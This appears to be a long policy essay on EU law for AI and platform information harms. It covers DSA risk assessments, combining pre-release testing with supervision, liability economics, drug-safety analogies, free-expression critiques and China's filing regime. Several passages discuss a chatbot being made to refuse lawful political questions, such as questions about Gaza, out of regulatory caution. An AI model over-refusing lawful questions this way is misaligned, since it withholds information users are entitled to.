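Codes under the DSA are supposed to include performance indicators, but some of the numbers are hard to interpret. In its report under the code for the second half of 2025, Meta (2026) reported acting against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter and 1.1 billion in the fourth, but its estimate of fake accounts as a share of daily users rose from about 4 percent to 5 percent. Meta may have been working harder against a growing problem, and the number of removals alone would have made the fourth quarter look like a success. Meta also wrote that, after content policy changes it announced in January 2025, it was still evaluating whether the practices in its report apply to its products, which makes the report an awkward basis for a benchmark.

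The second document is the Commission's 2024 guidelines on risks to elections. They recommend preparing for each election separately, with staff who know the country, and directing voters to official information. For generative AI, they recommend labelling deepfakes and basing answers about elections on reliable sources as far as possible. A company can choose other measures but should be able to show that they work equally well. The guidelines also recommend a review after the vote, and Meta's *Regulatory and Other Transparency Reports* includes a separate series for these reviews. The video platform in the example could use such a review to compare the rate of errors voters received with the 0.5 percent the pilot predicted.

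### Companies' power to define the risks

This system's obvious weakness is that the company chooses the risks, the scale and the evidence, then assesses its own work. The DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* calls systemic risk "elusive" and says that Article 34 leaves considerable room for interpretation. Companies have used that room. Watolla, for example, quotes X describing many harms as extensions of "offline risks" and emphasizing "bad actors", which shifts attention away from the design of the service. Definitions may also change with politics. Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports* finds subtle changes in how American companies wrote about misinformation and hate speech in their 2025 reports, as tension grew between Brussels and Washington.

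The most detailed evidence for the objection comes from ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026). The Hague-based civil society organisation reviewed three rounds of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The companies listed their criteria but didn't explain how much risk they considered acceptable or how they had measured it. TikTok, for instance, rated the residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" without saying which rights the rating referred to. The later reports were easier to read but contained little more substance. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* likewise found no substantive progress between the first two sets of published reports in their treatment of elections and public debate.

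Supporters of the DSA answer that a company's risk assessment is only a first claim, which others can contest. The Commission can demand internal data, inspect premises and require companies to explain their algorithms. It provisionally found the shopping platform Temu's risk assessment too generic. Independent auditors check compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data that the public can't see. Marsh (2024), in *Researching Systemic Risks under the Digital Services Act*, concluded from work with outside researchers that many of the researchers' difficulties were practical, and that they could identify possible systemic risks even though the term is vaguely defined.

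Companies also do not make the final decision on whether they pose a systemic risk. The EU's General Court rejected Amazon's argument that online shops pose no such risk, citing the risk of illegal content in online marketplaces. Amazon has appealed.

Outsiders have already challenged some of the companies' accounts. ECNL compared YouTube's risk report with separate figures on content moderation from the first half of 2025. Users complained about 483,750 decisions, and YouTube reversed 247,357 of them, or 51 percent. People are more likely to appeal when they think a decision is wrong, so this doesn't mean that half of all YouTube's decisions were mistaken. But ECNL found no real discussion in the risk report of why there were so many reversals or how they affected free expression.

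KGI's *Measuring Risk* (2026) compared Meta's and TikTok's risk reports with internal documents and found significant gaps between what the companies said publicly about mitigation and the evidence of what they did. But those documents came out through lawsuits in the United States, not through the DSA. The reply to the objection is therefore much stronger for regulators, who can ask the video platform for its error rates, than for members of the public, who may see only the word "medium".

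## The case for combining them

A regulator who obtains the video platform's error rates knows how often its summaries mislead voters, but not why. The cause may be a weakness that the model's developer noticed in testing months earlier and described in a report to a different office. People who want to combine the two kinds of rule have cases like this in mind. Their argument has four premises:

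1. Information harms come from a model and its distribution together.
2. Neither testers before release nor supervisors after it have enough information alone.
3. Each stage improves the other.
4. Overlapping duties cost less than gaps.

A legislature could accept that both kinds of rule are necessary and still run them separately. The case for combining them therefore depends heavily on whether findings from one stage improve the other.

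### Faults and reach

After its changes, the video platform reached an error rate of one in 200. At that rate, a small app that gives 10,000 answers about voting would give 50 misleading ones, and a search engine that gives 20 million would give 100,000. The developer has the most control over the error rate, and the service has the most control over the reach.

Distribution can also change the harm. Hacker and colleagues expect that when a recommender system amplifies a harmful output, the risk will exceed the sum of the model's risk and the platform's. In their example, a developer can reduce bias with more varied training data and output filters, but a platform may still concentrate the remaining biased output on vulnerable people. The platform then has to change its recommender system, even if this reduces "user engagement".

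Neither faults nor their reach can realistically be reduced to zero. Hacker and colleagues regard some false output as inevitable in current language models, and a service without reach has no users. So if harm is a fault multiplied by its reach, the law cannot eliminate it by controlling only whichever factor is easier to control.

A better objection is that some harms need only a model or only a platform. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague with a downloaded tool and emails it to her employer needs no recommender system. A hoax that a person typed can spread across a platform without any AI. The premise therefore doesn't hold for all information harms. It does hold for harms that grow with scale, such as false election answers in a search engine, and these are the most likely to become systemic.

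### Reciprocal risk analysis

Hacker and colleagues conclude that companies should assess a model and the platform that carries it together. They call this "reciprocal risk analysis" and cite an earlier study, Hacker (2024), *The AI Act between Digital and Sectoral Regulations*. The company reassesses the platform's existing risks with the AI in place, reassesses the model's risks on that platform, and then looks for risks that exist only because the two have merged.

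Their main example is Microsoft's search engine Bing, which has a built-in chatbot. They argue that Microsoft has to measure the model's safety and also assess how the chatbot changes the way people find information, and how the search engine's reach turns a model's errors into a problem for society. They don't work through the example, but an assessment of election information might go as follows.

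Microsoft would start with the risks of ordinary search. A search engine can protect voters by ranking the electoral authority's page first. If a chatbot's answer appears above the results, many voters will never look at them, so Microsoft can't assume that this safeguard still works as well.

Microsoft would then need to retest the model under the conditions in which people use Bing, with the search tool switched on. The developer may have found few errors when testing it with single questions in English, but Bing's users ask in many languages, add follow-up questions and may be in a hurry on the last day of registration. An error rate that is tolerable in a program for drafting emails may be too high here.

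The merger could also create a feedback loop. If readers stop clicking through to local news sites, those sites may lose income and publish less about local elections, leaving the chatbot with poorer sources for later answers. Testing the model alone would not reveal this, nor would assessing a search engine without a chatbot.

The method is more a list of questions than a procedure. It has no scale for the combined risk and no threshold for unacceptable risk, so a company could complete all three parts and still report only that the risk is "medium". But it makes omissions easier to spot, so a regulator can ask Microsoft for the missing part.

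### What testers and supervisors can see

Testers can change one setting at a time to find the cause of a fault, but they can't watch millions of people use the product. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that no one can fully predict a system's effects from information gathered before its release, partly because connecting the system to other tools can expand its abilities in unexpected ways.

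They distinguish three kinds of information that become available later: which products use a model, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow. They want governments to link these. A hundred reports of false polling dates suggest a much higher error rate if the chatbot answered a thousand questions about voting than if it answered ten million. And without knowing which model each product used, a regulator can't tell whether errors in five products have a common cause.

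Much of this information belongs to different companies. One firm may develop a model, another may host it, and a third may build the chatbot that voters use. If the developer has published the weights, some users will run the model on their own computers, and nobody will have a full record of its use.

However, Google and Meta both develop models and run the platforms that carry them, so they can already compare test results with actual use. Any developer can also release a product to a few thousand people first and learn from them. On this view, the problem is access to information, and solving it doesn't require a second set of duties.

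A limited release is a small exercise in supervision after release, so it supports the premise more than it refutes it. It may also end before the next election. The point about Google and Meta is stronger, because in their case it is mostly regulators and the public who lack the information, and a duty to share it might be enough. The premise holds more fully for a company that builds its service on another firm's model, because that company may never have seen the developer's test results.

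### Safety rules and liability

Economists have long studied a similar choice for accidents, between setting safety rules beforehand and making whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards (liability). In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the Harvard law professor Steven Shavell wrote that the choice depends on four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to run.

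Liability works well when a man fells a tree beside his neighbour's garage, because he knows the tree better than any official does and the neighbour knows whom to sue. Safety rules work better for many health and environmental risks, because the harm may exceed a firm's assets, be hard to trace, or affect so many people so slightly that no victim would bother to sue.

Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), works out when to use both. A party spends an amount x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society does best if the party minimises x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under liability alone, the party minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that someone sues and y is the value of its assets. If a lawsuit is uncertain or the harm exceeds the assets, the party spends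 too little on care.

A regulator can require a minimum level of care but doesn't know how dangerous each party is, so the minimum is too strict for some and too lax for others. When parties are also liable for the harm they cause, each takes the required level of care or the level that liability makes worthwhile, whichever is higher.

In Shavell's numerical example, potential harms range from $10,000 to $100,000. A regulator who relied on safety rules alone would require everyone to spend $86.12 on care.

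| Party's assets | Chance of a lawsuit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Safety rule | $86.12 |

When a lawsuit is likely, the more dangerous parties spend more than the required minimum to avoid being sued, so the regulator can lower that minimum for everybody. But nobody spends more than the minimum if the chance of a lawsuit falls to 50 percent and assets are low, so liability adds nothing to regulation in that case.

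False election answers resemble that last case. A voter who misses a deadline may never learn that a chatbot was at fault, and few people would go to court over one lost vote. Read literally, Shavell's model then implies using only safety rules. Advocates of combining the two kinds of rule therefore can't rely on his conclusion alone and need a second stage that finds harm without waiting for a victim to sue.

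Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987; journal version 1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, examined another weakness of liability. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if a court decides that it took too little care, and the firm can't be sure how much care the court will demand. A firm that is fairly sure takes more care than is worthwhile for society, because a little extra care greatly improves its chance of winning. A firm that is very unsure takes too little, because extra care hardly changes its chances. A safety rule helps when firms would take too little care but makes matters worse when they would take too much. Where a rule helps, it should generally demand less than the ideal level of care, because the threat of liability makes up the difference.

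The DSA requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which leaves companies with similar uncertainty. A nervous company might make its chatbot refuse lawful questions about politics, and adding a pre-release rule could increase the refusals. The model of Kolstad and colleagues is therefore a reason not to assume that two kinds of rule are always better than one.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, doubts that either model gives a good reason for using both liability and regulation. In Kolstad and colleagues' model, a safety rule alone could produce the ideal level of care. In Shavell's, the advantage of combining them depends on some parties escaping lawsuits and courts not raising damages to compensate. If half escape, a court could double the damages for the rest, up to the value of their assets.

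Schmitz gives a sounder reason for combining rules with liability, which is that parties differ in wealth. Safety rules restrain those with too little money to fear a lawsuit, and liability makes richer ones take further precautions. The owners of a "nudification" app and a large social platform differ in this way, which somewhat supports applying a product rule to both and supervising the platform more closely.

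The analogy between supervision and liability has limits. A court awards damages after harm occurs, while a supervisor can demand data or order a change beforehand. Liability costs little to administer until there is an accident, but supervision needs permanent staff. Shavell's basic model also assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do, and the developer of a new chatbot may not. Most importantly, none of these models includes a regulator that learns from one accident how to write a better safety rule for the next product, so they can't show that each stage improves the other.

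Shavell's point about weak incentives also applies to fines. Suppose supervisors catch one breach in ten and the largest possible fine is €1.2 billion. A company would then expect to pay at most €120 million for a breach, however much damage the breach did.

### The comparison with drug safety

Drug regulation combines approval before sale with monitoring afterwards. Trials before approval miss side effects partly because they enroll relatively few people. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has about a one in four chance of including any cases. Once a million people take the drug, about 100 of them will have the side effect.

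Drug safety problems often emerge after approval. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a systematic review of treatments for acute injuries, about a third of the new drugs approved between 2001 and 2010 later needed significant safety action. The most common action was a new boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label. The review also cites an older estimate that a drug has a 20 percent chance of receiving a new boxed warning or leaving the market over 25 years.

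*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers all 52 new cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its accelerated route from 2011 to 2020. Of these, 36 (69 percent) had at least one later safety action, and half of those had their first within 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new warnings and precautions, and the FDA's safety concerns led to only two withdrawals. These drugs aren't typical, but the study shows that monitoring can correct the conditions for using a product without removing it from the market.

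The FDA also uses approval to decide what to study next. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of the 110 new drugs and biologics the agency approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one requirement for further research. If a chatbot did badly on election questions in Spanish before release, a similar rule could require its developer to sample its Spanish answers afterward. Any new errors would then become test questions for the next model.

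Such feedback doesn't happen by itself. Stein and colleagues note that incident reporting in healthcare works best when standard corrective actions follow, and that accident investigation has sharply reduced transport deaths, but only in high-income countries. A database of chatbot errors would achieve very little if no developer had to consult it.

Monitoring can weaken the first stage if it becomes an excuse for lighter tests. According to *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics*, the FDA's faster routes often allow approval after fewer and shorter trials, and studies have associated faster approval with more safety problems later. Some added risk may be acceptable to get a cancer drug to dying patients sooner, but it is harder to justify for a chatbot that the public could easily do without for another month.

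The economic models carry the same danger, since Shavell and Kolstad and colleagues both recommend a lower safety standard when liability backs it up. That is sensible only if the second stage works. If a government relaxes the tests and then fails to pay for the monitoring, users may be less safe than under strict tests alone. Each stage therefore improves the other only where someone has a duty to act on the findings and the first stage keeps a firm minimum.

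Information harms are also harder to trace than drug side effects. A patient usually knows which drug she took and at what dose, and a doctor can record what happened next. A voter may not remember which chatbot he asked, and the same question may get a different answer the next day. If he doesn't vote, the cause could be the chatbot, wrong information from a friend, the weather or a lack of interest. The company may have changed the model since he asked, whereas a pill normally has the same ingredients from year to year.

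Researchers can also compare patients who took a drug with similar patients who did not. This comparison is harder to make for false information, which affects nearly everyone because people who never use a chatbot still talk to people who do. A monitoring system can count false answers fairly well, but lost votes will be hard to count and lost trust even harder to measure. Drug safety is therefore a good model for passing findings between stages, but findings about information harms are likely to be less certain than findings about drugs.

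### The cost of overlap

Two sets of duties can make a company assess the same feature twice, with different forms and for different officials. In *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework*, a study for the European Parliament, Graux, Garstka and colleagues (2025) find that many EU digital duties are justifiable individually but often duplicate or contradict each other when several apply to the same company and product. They warn that this delays products and burdens small European firms more than multinationals, which can more easily afford lawyers.

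The strongest objection to combining them is that the two systems would overlap. The drawbacks of overlap are fairly certain, while the benefits depend on catching harms that may not occur. Duplication can also reduce safety if engineers spend their time on paperwork, and a company that fears two regulators may block more lawful answers than one that fears a single regulator.

The premise is hard to prove in general because it weighs the cost of extra assessments against damage to public debate, and nobody can price that damage with much confidence. It is most plausible for the largest services. A second assessment of a search engine with 100 million users costs very little per user, and a missed fault could affect an election. The premise is much less plausible for a small firm whose chatbot answers questions about train tickets. Combining the rules makes most sense if the heavier duties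 apply only where a service reaches many people or the harm is irreversible.

Graux and colleagues propose reducing the cost while keeping both kinds of rule. For the short term, they recommend joint guidance, coordinated enforcement and mutual recognition, in which one authority accepts an assessment that a company made for another authority. The savings would depend on how a government pairs the stages.

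### Three ways to pair the stages

Governments could give companies parallel duties, let compliance with one law count for the other, or put one authority in charge of both stages. All three arrangements need test results, triggers for reassessment and an incident record, but they handle them differently.

| Arrangement | Test results | Triggers for reassessment | Incident record |
|---|---|---|---|
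| Parallel duties | The developer gives the service the results that matter for its product, and each authority can request the other's file | Each law has its own, but the authorities tell each other when one occurs | Two records with shared definitions, so that staff can match cases |
| Compliance with one law counts for the other | The accepting authority receives enough detail to check that the tests covered its own risks | A major change or newly discovered risk suspends recognition until the company reassesses | One record that both authorities can search |
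| One authority for both | Staff who review models pass the results to staff who supervise services | One list covers new models, new features, new audiences and clusters of incidents | One record links each incident to a model version and a service |

Parallel duties give regulators a second chance to catch a mistake. If the office that reviews models misses a model's weakness in Spanish, the office that supervises search engines may still find it. This is also the most expensive arrangement, and it fails if the offices don't share information, because a service could spend months looking for a fault that the developer had already documented.

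Letting one assessment count for two laws saves work when the risks are the same. Under the AI Act's recitals, a company with a model inside a very large service is presumed to meet the corresponding AI Act duties if it meets its DSA duties, unless significant risks outside the DSA emerge. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, sees this as recognition that the same measures can sometimes reduce the risks under both laws. Hacker and colleagues think this can work only if the assessment covers the effects that model and platform have on each other. Otherwise a company could receive credit for examining a risk that neither assessment had considered.

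A single authority has the fewest handovers. If complaints about a wrong deadline rose on a Monday, its staff could check the model's test results the same day and order a new test by the end of the week. The European Commission is already partly in this position because it supervises the systemic-risk duties under both laws. But a single authority's mistake can affect the whole system, and its two teams may work as separately as two agencies would.

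The incident record is probably the most useful of the three links for dealing with false answers. An entry could include the question, the answer, the date, the language, the model version and whether the chatbot searched the web. An official could see whether a wrong deadline came from the model or an outdated web page, and whether other services had the same problem. The record would also contain people's political questions. Stein and colleagues list privacy among the main obstacles to monitoring, along with cost, commercial secrets and the risk that reports of misuse will teach others how to do it. They suggest that users donate their data or that companies anonymise it first. Even an anonymous record would give officials an unusually detailed view of what citizens ask about politics, and one office will hold more of that information if a government joins the two stages more closely.

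## The case against supervising information as a systemic risk

Officials who can see what citizens ask chatbots about politics may also want to influence the answers. Critics of the Digital Services Act believe that the European Commission already has too much of this influence over social media, and they expect the AI Act to extend it to AI models. They object that the duties threaten free expression, that nobody can clearly define a systemic risk, and that compliance costs too much. Most would still accept laws against particular acts, such as making a sexual deepfake, but they oppose a general duty to manage the effects of lawful speech.

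### Pressure on lawful speech

The DSA requires the largest services to reduce negative effects on "civic discourse", a term it doesn't define. Suppose a post on a large platform exaggerates the crimes of immigrants without breaking any law. The company loses almost nothing by deleting it, while leaving it up might count against the company in an investigation that could end in a large fine. Critics expect the company to delete the post, and thousands like it, without any official asking. *The Digital Services Act*, published by the Irish research institute IIEA, describes the related concern that such vague criteria let private companies and the Commission shape public debate with too little to restrain them.

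In *The European Commission's Approach to DSA Systemic Risk is Concerning for Freedom*, Barata and Calvet-Bademunt (2023) criticised the Commission's 2023 report on Russian disinformation. The report treated anything a Kremlin-aligned account published as a potential cause of systemic risk. An account could count as aligned for repeating the Kremlin's narratives in its own words, even if it had no link to the Russian state. One claim the report treated as problematic was that Europe would run out of gas in the winter, a claim that a pensioner worried about heating bills might also have made. The report measured how many people such posts could reach, but the two lawyers found no clear evidence in it that the posts had caused unacceptable harm.

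Their legal standard comes from international human rights law, under which a restriction on expression must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary. Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte (2025), in *Are Risks the New Rights?*, argue that regulating speech through risk is particularly problematic under this test. One reason is that a duty to reduce "risk" doesn't tell a speaker in advance which words are forbidden. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt also quote the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression, an independent expert, as saying that states should protect people's right to receive foreign news and propaganda even during armed conflict, unless a restriction meets international standards.

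A company may also respond to pressure without a formal order. Thierry Breton, the commissioner in charge of the DSA until September 2024, suggested during the French riots of July 2023 that platforms could face shutdowns if they didn't act against problematic content. He retreated after civil society groups protested. That autumn he wrote to several platforms urging them to remove violent content and misinformation about the war between Israel and Hamas. Barata and Calvet-Bademunt objected that such letters bypassed the DSA's own procedures. A letter also gives a company much less to challenge in court than a Commission decision does.

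*The Digital Services Act Meets the AI Act* (Calvet-Bademunt and Barata, 2024), by the same two lawyers, extends the argument to AI models. They find the AI Act's reference to negative effects on "society as a whole" especially vague, and they point out that the AI Office belongs to the same Commission department that enforces the DSA. They also note that the UN rapporteur had raised concerns about the DSA's systemic-risk duty. A nervous developer might respond by making its chatbot refuse questions about Gaza, and few people would notice because there would be no deleted post to find.

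### The House Judiciary Committee's documents

The sharpest version of the objection comes from the Republican majority on the US House Judiciary Committee. Its staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) accused the EU of using the DSA to impose censorship worldwide. A second staff report, *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), used internal documents that the committee had obtained from technology companies by subpoena.

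Some of these documents support the worry about informal influence. The committee counted more than 90 meetings of platforms, campaigners and Commission officials between late 2022 and 2024, in working groups attached to the EU's disinformation code. The code was voluntary, but Google employees wrote privately that companies didn't "really have a choice" about joining such initiatives. In August 2024, Breton wrote to Elon Musk, the owner of X, to warn him about possible effects in the EU of a live interview with Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The Commission tried to present the letter as one Breton had sent on his own, without approval.

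The documents from TikTok are the most direct evidence that the DSA changed a company's speech rules. In 2023, TikTok began revising its guidelines to comply with the act. The rules that took effect in 2024 covered "coded statements" that normalise unequal treatment, media "presented out of context" and misinformation that undermines public trust. According to an internal summary, the changes mainly concerned compliance with the DSA. Because the guidelines were global, the changes also applied to Americans.

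This shows that TikTok wrote broad and rather vague rules in response to a broad and vague law, much as the critics predicted. It doesn't show whether the Commission chose the wording, or how many lawful posts TikTok removed under those rules. The committee also selected the documents, and its descriptions of them need checking. For example, it says a Commission workshop in May 2025 recommended continuous review of "[global] community guidelines", but the committee added the word "global".

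House Judiciary Committee Democrats replied to the first report in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The Republicans had written that a Commission workshop classified the phrase "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. In the full exercise, an imaginary user posted a picture of a woman in a hijab with the caption "Terrorist in disguise" and repeatedly sent harassing messages to a 16-year-old girl. The Democrats also noted that companies may apply separate rules in Europe, and that TikTok had refused a Polish request to remove a post about electric vehicles. A company that wants one set of rules worldwide may still find it cheaper to adopt the strictest.

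### Evidence on over-removal

Over-removal means deleting posts that the law allows. According to Commission figures cited by the Democrats, platforms make more than 99 percent of moderation decisions on their own initiative to enforce their own terms, while orders from authorities account for less than 0.001 percent of removals. These figures, which come from counting the stated ground for each decision, are good evidence that officials do not order deletions in bulk. They are of little use for detecting indirect pressure, because a post that TikTok removed under a rule it had written for the DSA would count as the company's own decision.

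*Preventing “Torrents of Hate” or Stifling Free Expression Online?*, a 2024 study by The Future of Free Speech, where Barata and Calvet-Bademunt were fellows, used a more direct method. Researchers collected comments from large Facebook pages and YouTube channels in France, Germany and Sweden, recorded which later disappeared, and had legal experts assess them under national law. Between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the missing comments were lawful, depending on the country and platform.

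These high figures are better evidence that a great deal of lawful speech is deleted than that the DSA is responsible. Platforms have their own reasons to remove lawful material such as spam and insults, and an outsider often can't tell whether the platform, the page's owner or the writer deleted a comment. The data also date from the summer of 2023, before the DSA's duties for the largest services began.

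YouTube reversed about half of the decisions that users appealed in early 2025, but that doesn't show whether the DSA caused the original decisions. To isolate the DSA's effect, researchers would need to compare similar posts before and after a rule change, preferably in countries inside and outside the EU. If a platform applies the same rules worldwide, countries outside the EU can't serve as a comparison group.

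### Design changes, complaints and courts

A narrower reading of the DSA would remove much of the danger. On this reading, parliaments decide which speech is illegal, and the Commission may demand measures against particular content only if it belongs to an illegal category. When lawful speech contributes to a risk, the Commission may demand only measures that apply regardless of content. It could ask a platform to slow any post that spreads unusually fast, but not to remove posts that predict gas shortages. The same limit would apply in a crisis, when the Commission may act faster.

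This line is easy to apply to many information harms. A chatbot can link to the electoral authority whenever someone asks about a voting deadline, whichever party they support. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) fined X over misleading verification marks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. X could correct all three without removing any opinions.

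Other measures are less neutral than they look. Slowing viral posts hurts an unknown campaigner more than a politician who is on television every night. Sending readers to official sources helps with questions about polling hours, but it favours the government when people are asking whether the government is lying. The limit also binds only the Commission. A company can still ban lawful posts under its own terms because it guesses that officials would approve, so companies may remove too much even if the Commission respects the limit.

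The DSA partly addresses this by also requiring companies to assess risks to free expression. Tech Policy Press' *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* notes that the EU's first overview of these risks lists excessive moderation by companies as a possible harm to civic discourse. Users also have a right to complain. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, Meta has promised people in the EU easily accessible ways to challenge moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram. This helps people whose posts have been removed, but it doesn't address self-censorship.

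Courts provide a further check. In November 2025, the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's challenge to its designation as a very large platform, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *DSA* (2025) announced. According to a report carried by SpaceDaily, the judges accepted that the rules interfere with the freedom to conduct a business and potentially with freedom of expression, but considered this justified by the law's aims. The case was about whether Amazon should have the duties that come with designation. It didn't test a demand that a platform reduce harm to civic discourse, where the objection has most force. A ruling on such a demand could come years after the election that prompted it.

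The free-expression objection is therefore weak against rules on product design, transparency and complaints, but much stronger against unofficial requests about lawful political content. The Commission could respond by publishing every such request for users, journalists and courts to see.

### No agreed way to identify a systemic risk

Suppose a chatbot gives voters in one region the wrong deadline. A computer scientist might measure the error rate, a political scientist might look for a fall in turnout, and a lawyer might ask whether anyone lost the right to vote. They could disagree about whether this is a systemic risk without any of them making a mistake. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario call this the "convergence problem", as Hacker and colleagues explain in their literature review. Each discipline has its own legitimate way of finding and describing such risks, the results may be incompatible,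 and no regulator or company has a sound basis for declaring one of them correct.

More data wouldn't settle every such disagreement. Some people see a stream of hostile comments about a politician as harassment that drives others out of public life, while others see ordinary democratic argument. Hacker and colleagues cite the legal scholar Griffin, who holds that turning such broad concepts into concrete measures involves choices about values and struggles for power among regulators, platforms, campaigners and experts. On this view, rating a risk to civic discourse as "medium" is partly a political judgment, even though it looks like a measurement.

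Palumbo (2025), in *Delegated Powers, Political Choices*, turns this into a constitutional argument. Under case law that began with the 1958 *Meroni* judgment, the EU legislature may delegate only clearly defined powers. It must make political choices itself, including balancing conflicting interests and setting the basis for serious restrictions of fundamental rights. In a 2012 case about sea patrols, the Court of Justice held that the legislature had to decide what powers border guards would have over the people they intercepted. Palumbo argues that companies and the Commission make comparable choices when they decide what good civic discourse is and how much free expression to give up for it.

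Defenders can answer that the legislature made the main choices when it listed the categories of risk and required proportionate measures. The open wording also let the DSA cover chatbots. But a measure can be judged proportionate only after someone has decided what the harm is. The EU's courts have yet to rule on whether the systemic-risk duties delegate too much, so the defect Palumbo describes is a serious possibility but not an established one. In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) similarly argues that the AI Act builds uncertainty about systemic risk into the law instead of resolving it.

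### The comparison with banks

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance, where it has a clearer meaning. Hacker and colleagues quote the EU's definition for financial supervision, which describes it as disruption of the financial system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. Regulators can also quantify it. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, scores large banks on indicators grouped into five equally weighted categories. The score for each indicator is the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks, in hundredths of a percent. A bank with 3 percent of the total in every category scores 300. The threshold for a systemically important bank is 130, and a bank that scores 300 must hold extra capital worth 1.5 percent of its risk-weighted assets.

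Some of these categories have rough counterparts for AI services.

| Category for banks | What regulators count | A possible counterpart for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | Monthly users |
| Interconnectedness | Claims and debts between financial institutions | Products that depend on the same model |
| Substitutability | Payments handled and assets held for clients | Users with no other regular source of news |
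| Complexity | Derivatives and assets that are hard to value | Outside tools and data sources that the chatbot uses |
| Cross-border activity | Foreign claims and liabilities | Countries and languages served |

The EU already uses size indicators of this kind in the DSA's user threshold and the AI Act's threshold for training computation. Like the Basel score, they identify companies whose failures might matter, but they do not establish that anything has gone wrong.

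The two fields differ more in how easily a failure can be recognised. A bank fails when it can't pay what it owes, and its accounts usually show how much is missing. Public debate has no comparable accounts, and citizens disagree about what its collapse would look like. The Basel scores used by financial regulators date from after the 2008 crisis and don't predict the next one, but two officials with the same data can use them to reach the same score. The companies that Watolla compared didn't agree on how many levels of severity to use.

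Supporters of the DSA expect practice to narrow the meaning of "systemic risk". *Making Systemic Risk Assessments Work* acknowledges that these assessments are new to companies, academics and regulators, but describes a "virtuous loop" in which they could help address the harms of content moderation. AlgorithmWatch's *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (2024) offers one way to start. The group collected more than 30 real cases, picked out seven in a "grey area", and asked outside experts for arguments for and against calling them systemic. Regulators could publish similar reasoning with each decision for companies to learn from.

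Regulators could also measure specific harms instead of civic discourse as a whole. For example, they can count how often a chatbot gives the wrong voting deadline, in which languages, and to how many people, then set a public limit. Such limits would answer the vagueness objection for false answers about voting, and probably for sexual deepfakes. They wouldn't help with polarisation or distrust, where people disagree about what to count.

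### Compliance costs

Vague duties are also expensive, because a company that doesn't know what the regulator wants will assess everything. Karathanasis (2025), in *AI Act and DSA*, calls this "over-assessment" and argues that companies end up proving their compliance when they could be preventing harm. For example, one rule lets a very large service's DSA compliance count under the AI Act, except for significant risks that the DSA doesn't cover. The company still has to look for those risks, which may be much of the work the rule was supposed to save.

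Karathanasis worries most about small and medium-sized firms. Their direct burden should be limited, because the systemic-risk duties apply only to the largest services and the most capable models. A small firm may still face an indirect burden if a large customer demands test reports before buying its software. He proposes remedies that would keep both laws, including clearer categories of risk and a "once only" principle, under which a company wouldn't have to report the same information twice.

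Few reliable figures exist for what double assessment costs companies. The DSA caps the yearly supervision fee for very large services at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. Lawyers, auditors and engineers cost more than the fee, but companies seldom report these expenses separately for each law. Without those figures, the claims that double assessment holds back innovation and that it costs large companies almost nothing are both plausible but unmeasured.

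American critics add that the EU designed the costs to fall on foreign firms. The list of very large services only partly supports this claim. Peers counts nearly half of the designated companies as non-American, including the Chinese firms AliExpress, TikTok, Temu and Shein, and European ones such as Zalando and Booking.com. However, some American companies run several services on the list, so American companies do a larger share of the work than the company count suggests.

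### China's combined system

China already combines control before release with continuing supervision, and links them more tightly than the EU does. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people, the provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image, as well as discrimination, obscenity, and false and harmful information.

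The provider first tests its own model. A technical document from 2024, which led to a national standard the following year, lists 31 safety risks, eight of which concern core socialist values. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of 1,000, at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a sample of questions it should answer.

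The provider then submits its results, test questions and list of blocked keywords to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there run their own tests and send the file to the national office, which publishes the names of the services that pass. The procedure is formally a filing, but in practice it works much like a licence. A company that builds a product on a listed model usually goes through a simpler local registration.

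Supervision continues after launch. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report it to the authorities. Since September 2025, providers have also had to put a hidden mark in the metadata of synthetic content and add a visible or audible notice where the content could mislead the public. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden mark and warn users about content that is, or seems to be, AI-generated.

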